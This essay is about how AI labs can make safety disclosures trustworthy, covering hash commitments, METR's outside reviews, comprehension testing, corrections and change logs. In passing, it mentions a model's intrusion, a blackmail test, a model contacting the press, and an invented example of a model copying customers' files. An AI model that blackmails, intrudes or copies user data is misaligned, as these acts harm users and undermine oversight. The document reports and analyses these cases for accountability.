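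Short texts need extra protection because people can guess them. If the hidden text is "The model broke into 4 of our 10 practice networks", a rival could hash that sentence with every number from 0 to 10 and see which hash matches the published one. To prevent this, the lab adds a long random string to the text before hashing it, and publishes the string later along with the text.

In April 2026, Anthropic published hashes of the details of unrepaired software weaknesses that Claude Mythos Preview had found, and said it would reveal the text once fixes were in place. Hashes suit this problem well because the need for secrecy ends when the weaknesses are fixed. When Anthropic publishes a matching text, readers will know that the company had written that description by April, but they won't learn from the hash whether the weakness was serious or whether the model found it without human help.

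A hash also doesn't force anyone to publish the text. A lab could publish hashes of ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, it should number its hashes, describe the subject of each, and give a date or event after which it will publish the text. Readers could then tell if a text was overdue.

Labs could also use hashes for redacted reports. A lab would publish a hash of the complete text, and the reviewer would confirm that the document they read matches it. This would identify which version the reviewer approved, which isn't always obvious. METR, for example, reviewed a February version of the Opus 4.6 report and a revised version from March. If a court ordered the lab to produce the original four years later, the hash would show whether the lab had produced the same document.

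### Who picks the reviewer

In the cases above, the labs gave METR access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report, but it hadn't requested one for the August report when thezvi wrote about it. A lab that picks its own reviewer can choose one who is lenient or lacks the relevant expertise.

For the March and May 2026 reviews, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions in future. With a veto, a company could commission ten honest reviews and block the three critical ones, and the public would be misled by seeing only the seven favourable ones. Anthropic let METR disclose throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR reported that Anthropic made no changes in May. In March, METR reworded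 one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and it disclosed the rewording.

METR takes no payment from labs for its evaluations and relies on donations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it could offend a lab and still fund its work. But labs give it free use of their models, and only they can grant access to their confidential information. A reviewer who expects to need a lab's permission again has a reason to be polite. So far Anthropic hasn't visibly punished METR for criticism, and three months after the May review it gave METR much deeper access than before. But one lab's behaviour over a few months doesn't show how another would react to a seriously damaging report.

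People can easily overestimate what a review covers. METR's review of the February 2026 risk report left out the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, which included the biological weapons rating that Anthropic later had to correct. METR might have missed the faulty filters even if it had examined those sections, but people who heard only that "METR reviewed the risk report" would have assumed that its review covered them.

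Reviewers also can't see what the lab itself has overlooked. In March, METR drew some confidence from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, but Anthropic hadn't yet discovered the January intrusion by an early version of the same model. Anthropic found the intrusion while collecting material for METR, so the prospect of a review can lead a lab to examine its own records more closely.

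Finally, most people have never heard of METR. Infobae explained what its initials stand for, and METR was a "research group" in the headline on KSL's story and a "group" in the one on Chan and Huamani's. A reader can't tell from "group says" whether the group spent 11 weeks with a company's internal data or only read its website. Reporters could fix this by writing, for example, "reviewers who saw Anthropic's internal data".

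A reviewer's record would help people decide how far to trust its endorsements. Suppose that 80 per cent of a lab's conclusions about risk are sound, and that a reviewer endorses 95 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the unsound ones. An endorsement should then raise a reader's confidence in a conclusion from 80 to 93 per cent. If the reviewer endorses everything, the reader's confidence should stay at 80 per cent.

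METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four reviews before November 2026, which a reviewer who endorsed everything would also have done. Better evidence of its independence is that it published a finding of inadequate evidence in May, and said publicly in November that Anthropic's report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

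## Testing how a disclosure is understood and correcting it

A lab can publish an accurate report, have METR confirm its conclusions, and still not know how readers understood it. It can test the report on some readers before publication and correct misunderstandings afterwards. Medical publishers and central banks have tested how well people understand their documents. Nobody appears to have published such a test of an AI lab's system card, risk report or incident report, so most of the evidence below comes from other fields.

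### One finding at three lengths

Most people will never open a 186-page report, so a lab can also summarize its findings in one sentence and on one page. The Bank of England began doing something similar with its quarterly inflation report in November 2017. For social media, it published its interest rate decision with a few icons. It also published a plain-English summary with charts, alongside the full report, which has its own, more technical summary.

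Bholat, Broughton and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing central bank communications with behavioural insights*, tested the two summaries and two shorter versions of their own. They randomly assigned each of 2,275 people in the UK one of the four and asked five questions about its content. They also asked how much a friend who spends £100 a week on groceries should budget for next year.

| Summary | Words | Average score out of 5 | Correct grocery budget |
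|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 879 | 2.0 | 27% |
| Plain English with charts | 1,069 | 2.5 | 30% |
| Plain English, cut by half | 535 | 2.6 | 35% |
| Rewritten around prices, pay and jobs | 407 | 2.9 | 58% |

The plain-English summary did better than the technical one, even though it was longer. In later experiments, the Behavioural Insights Team, which had worked with the Bank on the study, added charts to the technical text and removed them from the plain one. The charts made no significant difference, so the plain summary probably did better because of its simpler language.

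Even with the best version, people got about two out of five answers wrong. Half the participants spent 72 seconds or less reading. The questions were worded more like the plain versions than the technical one, which may have exaggerated the gap between them. But readers of all four summaries did about equally well on the interest rate, probably because every version displayed it prominently. A lab could likewise put its most important condition at the top of every layer.

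A layered text fails when people read the wrong layer. In February 2018 the Bank's technical summary had 40 per cent more page views than the plain one. It also fails when the claims in a short layer are stronger than the full report supports. Someone who didn't write the summary can check this by finding the passage in the full report that supports each sentence and noting any conditions the summary omits. The main drawback of layering is that writers have to make every later correction in all three layers.

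Labs already layer their disclosures to some extent. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has an executive summary of about five pages before the full argument. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for AI test results with a summary for policymakers and the public and a more detailed view for researchers. Both views draw on the same records, so their figures can't differ. If a lab hasn't published its prompts, the summary includes the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." People who tried the cards said in interviews that they liked them, but the interviews don't show whether readers understood the results correctly.

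*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) comes closer to testing an AI disclosure. It compared a long report with a short card about the risks and benefits of an AI system, using responses from 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary people. Developers gave the card 67 out of 100 for usability and the report 59. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. The documents described uses of AI, though, rather than a lab's defense of its own model's safety.

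### Limits and omissions

A lab can also state what a finding doesn't show, which takes almost no effort. For example, it could write, "This test does not measure how often the model would do this with its safeguards on."

In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For some releases, they suggested adding a sentence about whether the research could show cause and effect. For the control group, they suggested only replacing a word with a synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". They then checked 2,257 news stories.

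Such a sentence appeared in 15 per cent of stories when the researchers had tried to add one to the release and in 10 per cent when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. But press offices had rejected 45 of the 111 suggested sentences, and some releases already had one. Adams and colleagues also compared the releases as published, and found such a sentence in 20 per cent of stories when the release contained one and in practically none when it didn't. This second comparison was not randomised, but a reporter is unlikely to add a limitation that the release leaves out. As in the earlier study of university press releases, they found no evidence that the added sentences reduced coverage.

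Four out of five stories still dropped the limitation, so a separate sentence can't replace conditions inside the main one.

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, gives its writers a template for plain-language summaries with headings for the limitations of the evidence and how up to date it is. Santesso, Rader and colleagues (2015) tested an earlier redesign of these summaries in a trial, reported in *A summary to communicate evidence from systematic reviews to the public*. They gave 143 people in five countries either the existing format or a new one with a table of results in absolute numbers and a rating of the evidence. With the new format, 53 per cent understood the benefits, the harms and the quality of the evidence, compared with 18 per cent with the old one, and the improvement didn't depend on education.

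Writers can also be so cautious that readers learn nothing. *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries* examined 4,360 summaries published between 1995 and 2019 and found that 80 per cent had no conclusive message. Many of those probably reported weak evidence honestly. But 53 per cent gave no opinion on the treatment or an unclear one. Readers need to know whether a treatment failed, was never properly tested, or had conflicting results across studies. A lab should likewise state its conclusion, even when it lists many limitations.

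If a lab lists what it withheld and why, readers can better judge how much they are missing. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR lists the unpublished material it used and tries to mark each place where that material influenced its conclusions. Labs could mark their own reports the same way, but they would have to do it line by line, and the marks might reveal what kind of secret they were keeping.

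A list of redactions can't include what the lab never considered. When Anthropic discovered that its biological weapons filters had been off for contractors, it admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web. Even a perfect list of redactions in February would have left out this risk. Anthropic also warned that the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely, which was more useful to readers than a promise that the list was complete would have been.

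### An invented comprehension test

Suppose the lab in the earlier file-copying example wants to report its 3 cases in 100 runs, which happened in a simulated office with the safeguards off. It has two possible wordings and shows each to 200 people, assigned at random. It then asks what the result shows about the version that customers use:

- It copies customers' files about 3 per cent of the time.
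- It never copies customers' files.
- The test doesn't tell us.
- I don't know.

The third answer is correct, and the lab counts either of the first two as a misreading. Sixty people misread wording A (30 per cent) and 40 misread wording B (20 per cent), a difference of 10 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.3 × 0.7/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/200) = 0.043, or 4.3 points

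Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 18 points.

Wording B is therefore probably clearer on this question for people like those in the test, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. Testing 800 readers per wording would narrow the interval to between 6 and 14 points if the percentages stayed the same.

Wording B still misled a fifth of its readers, so it isn't good enough to publish, and the lab should probably try a third wording. The test also doesn't show how journalists or AI summaries would change the sentence, or whether people who chose to read about AI would understand it better than paid participants.

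The total number of misreadings can also fall while one kind of mistake becomes more common. Suppose that with wording A, 50 people wrongly thought the model copied customers' files and 10 wrongly thought it never did. With wording B, the numbers were 10 and 30. Switching to wording B would reduce misreadings from 60 to 40 but triple the number of people falsely reassured. A company has an interest in choosing that wording, so it should publish both numbers along with the questions. Ideally, an outsider would write the answer key from the full report.

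A lab could also mislead people by publishing only its successful tests. If it compared ten pairs of equally clear wordings, the chance that at least one pair would show a difference with a 95 per cent confidence interval excluding zero would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). It should therefore report how many wordings it tried.

Asking people whether they understood a disclosure isn't enough. In the Bank of England experiment, people who regularly read economic news were more likely to say they had understood the summary, but they didn't score significantly higher on comprehension. Questions that make people apply the information can reveal misunderstandings that recall questions would miss. For example, a lab could ask whether a customer should stop using the model, or whether a newspaper headline about the result is accurate.

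If 400 readers each spend five minutes on the test, it will take about 33 hours of their time, which is little compared with the work behind a system card. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because a reader could leak an unreleased result. To avoid this, the lab could change the model's name and the numbers but keep the sentence structure, or test its standard wording months in advance.

### Briefings and question sessions

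Labs already speak to journalists before a launch. Goldman interviewed Michael Gerstenhaber, who led work on Anthropic's AI platform, before the company released Claude Opus 4. In the remarks she quotes, he talks about Anthropic's hope of pushing its rivals to be safer but doesn't explain the blackmail test that soon made headlines. If Anthropic had briefed reporters on the test, they could have asked the testers what options the model had and checked a draft headline with them.

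Such a briefing takes researchers' time just before a release, when they have little to spare. Reporters may suspect that the company is trying to manage their coverage, especially if it invites only friendly outlets. The reporter who attends often doesn't write the headline, which is why Adams and colleagues analysed headlines separately. No one seems to have published a test of whether briefings make coverage of AI labs more accurate.

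A public question session would let readers raise misunderstandings that the lab hadn't thought of. Ben Pace proposed sessions with Anthropic's leaders in the LessWrong exchange discussed above. They would probably be hard to do, since Zac Hatfield-Dodds said he runs written comments past several colleagues, which he couldn't do in a live discussion. It would help to separate public material from confidential material beforehand, as he said he does in AI safety courses for Anthropic employees so that they know what they can discuss with family and friends.

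People also draw conclusions from what a spoken answer leaves out. According to a commenter on *Asks for Anthropic*, when Senator Cory Booker asked Jack Clark an open-ended question, Clark named helping the government deploy AI successfully as his top policy priority and didn't mention misalignment. The commenter concluded that Clark either didn't care much about misalignment or wasn't being very honest with policymakers. Clark may just have chosen one subject for a short answer, though the question was a good opportunity to raise a danger his company considers serious.

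Written sessions would avoid some of these problems. A lab could collect questions for a week, let the public vote on them, and publish its answers and a list of the popular questions it won't answer, with its reasons. But written answers would lack the spontaneity that makes a live session convincing, and the lab's lawyers could still make every answer vague. Nobody seems to have tested whether either kind of session improves public understanding of an AI lab's disclosures.

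### Change logs

A dated change log shows readers which version of a document they have and what the lab has changed. Anthropic handled the training-data error mentioned above well in the log of its Claude Opus 4.5 system card. It explained which data it had used, gave the page with the clarification, and said that the published scores came from a separate set of questions it hadn't trained on, so readers can tell what was wrong and whether it affected the result.

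The next day's entry lists a typo in a caption. Recording such details is harmless, but in a long log they can make an important correction hard to find, so a lab should list substantive changes separately.

A removed promise is harder to spot than a reworded one. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, compared the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy with the version of May 2025. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" (both are levels on its scale of dangerous capability). By May 2025 it was treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model, but its policy didn't publicly define ASL-4. Someone who read only the current policy wouldn't know the promise had existed. A change log should therefore list the commitments a lab has removed, with the date and the reason, and keep old versions available.

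A log of edits can't show a change in a lab's practice if the lab doesn't change the document. Stein-Perlman complained in 2024 that Anthropic had substantially raised one of its danger thresholds without officially updating the policy.

### Do corrections work?

In 2023 Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin published *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, which combined 74 research reports covering 60,861 participants. They concluded in the abstract that attempts to debunk such misinformation did not succeed on average. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected that this result came from averaging two different effects.

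Chan and Albarracin combined how much people corrected their beliefs with how much of the false belief remained, which they counted as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, explains the problem by comparing it to a diet. If someone who wants to lose ten pounds loses five, it would be absurd to count the five pounds lost as plus five and the five remaining as minus five, and conclude that the diet did nothing.

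In their reply to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the combined figure as a measure of whether corrections eliminate a false belief, and denied having suggested that corrections had no effect. They put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.28 to 0.50, which is modest but clearly above zero. Simmons got 0.48 with a slightly different method, but warned against citing either number because the studies were so different.

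The two sides also disagree about how many specialists were misled. Butler and colleagues found that 18 of 52 papers cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracin checked the same papers and counted six. They pointed out that page 1517 of the original article reports the separate effect of corrections. Simmons had already noted that most readers see only the abstract. The abstract gave a much gloomier impression than the full article, and even some professional researchers relied on it.

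Corrections therefore help, but they usually leave some of the false belief in place. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, reached a similar conclusion from 32 studies with 6,527 participants. They found corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original mistake, and worse after a delay or after people had heard the false claim several times. So a lab that notices an error in its own report should quickly correct it itself.

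In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) measured how much correcting an error harms the source. They showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported a false story about a Canadian who had become an executioner for the Islamic State group. Participants then saw a second feed, with or without a message about the error.

| Message about the error | People who believed the story | Change in trust in CBC, on a four-point scale |
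|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | – |
| A third party questions the story | 53% | −0.06 |
| CBC retracts the story | 19% | −0.11 |

CBC's retraction greatly reduced belief in the story and slightly reduced trust in CBC. When people saw both messages, trust fell by 0.14 to 0.17 points, and the order made no measurable difference. So an organisation that cares mainly about its reputation has some reason to stay silent and hope nobody notices, even though its readers would be much better off with a retraction. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found a similar conflict in two Chilean experiments with 1,472 people, in which political fact-checks made beliefs more accurate but reduced trust in the news.

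The comparison between CBC and the third party wasn't entirely fair, because CBC admitted its error while the third party only asked a sceptical question. Participants also saw the retraction soon after the story, whereas many people who read an alarming headline about an AI model will never see the correction, and those who do may see it weeks later. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with an AI lab's correction, and people who already distrust AI companies may react differently.

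The wording of a correction also matters. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* found that a vague correction with no alternative account worked no better than no correction. Direct corrections worked, and so did vague ones that gave an alternative account. A lab that wrote only "We have updated our description of the test" would probably achieve very little. It could instead write, "We reported that version 2 never copied the files. It copied them in 4 of 3,000 runs."

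The lab should also explain how it made the mistake, so that readers can judge whether to expect more. But that explanation may not make the correction more effective. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) found no benefit from telling people whether a false claim came from deception or an honest error.

Sam Bowman's deleted post about Claude contacting the press, discussed above, shows how an informal correction can go wrong. His new wording included the test conditions, but critics weren't persuaded, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior*. Deleting a post doesn't inform people who have already seen it, and makes the correction harder to compare with the original. He could have crossed out the original but left it visible, with the conditions beside it. His new wording also called the prompts "unusual but not super exotic", while he separately wrote that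 the behaviour was "not possible in normal usage", so a worried customer could reasonably ask where normal usage ended.

Anthropic corrected its February rating for biological weapons risk in its August report, but someone who follows an old link to the February report needs to find the correction there too. The easiest way to correct a formal report is to put a dated note at the top that links to the newer one.

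### A checklist for outsiders

A lab may have a good reason for failing one of these checks, so a failure justifies asking for an explanation but doesn't prove deceit.

1. Does the sentence people are quoting include every condition that would probably change the result?
2. Do the headline, the summary and the full report support the same conclusion?
3. Does the lab state what this particular finding doesn't show, and still give a conclusion?
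4. Does it list what it withheld and why, and has an outsider who saw the missing material said whether it matters?
5. Can you tell which statements about the future are plans and which are promises?
6. Does the document have a date, a version number and a log that includes removed commitments?
7. When the lab has corrected a mistake, does the original page say so, and does the correction state both the error and the truth?
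8. Has the lab tested whether readers understand the document, and published the questions, the number of wordings it tried, and the mistakes in both directions?
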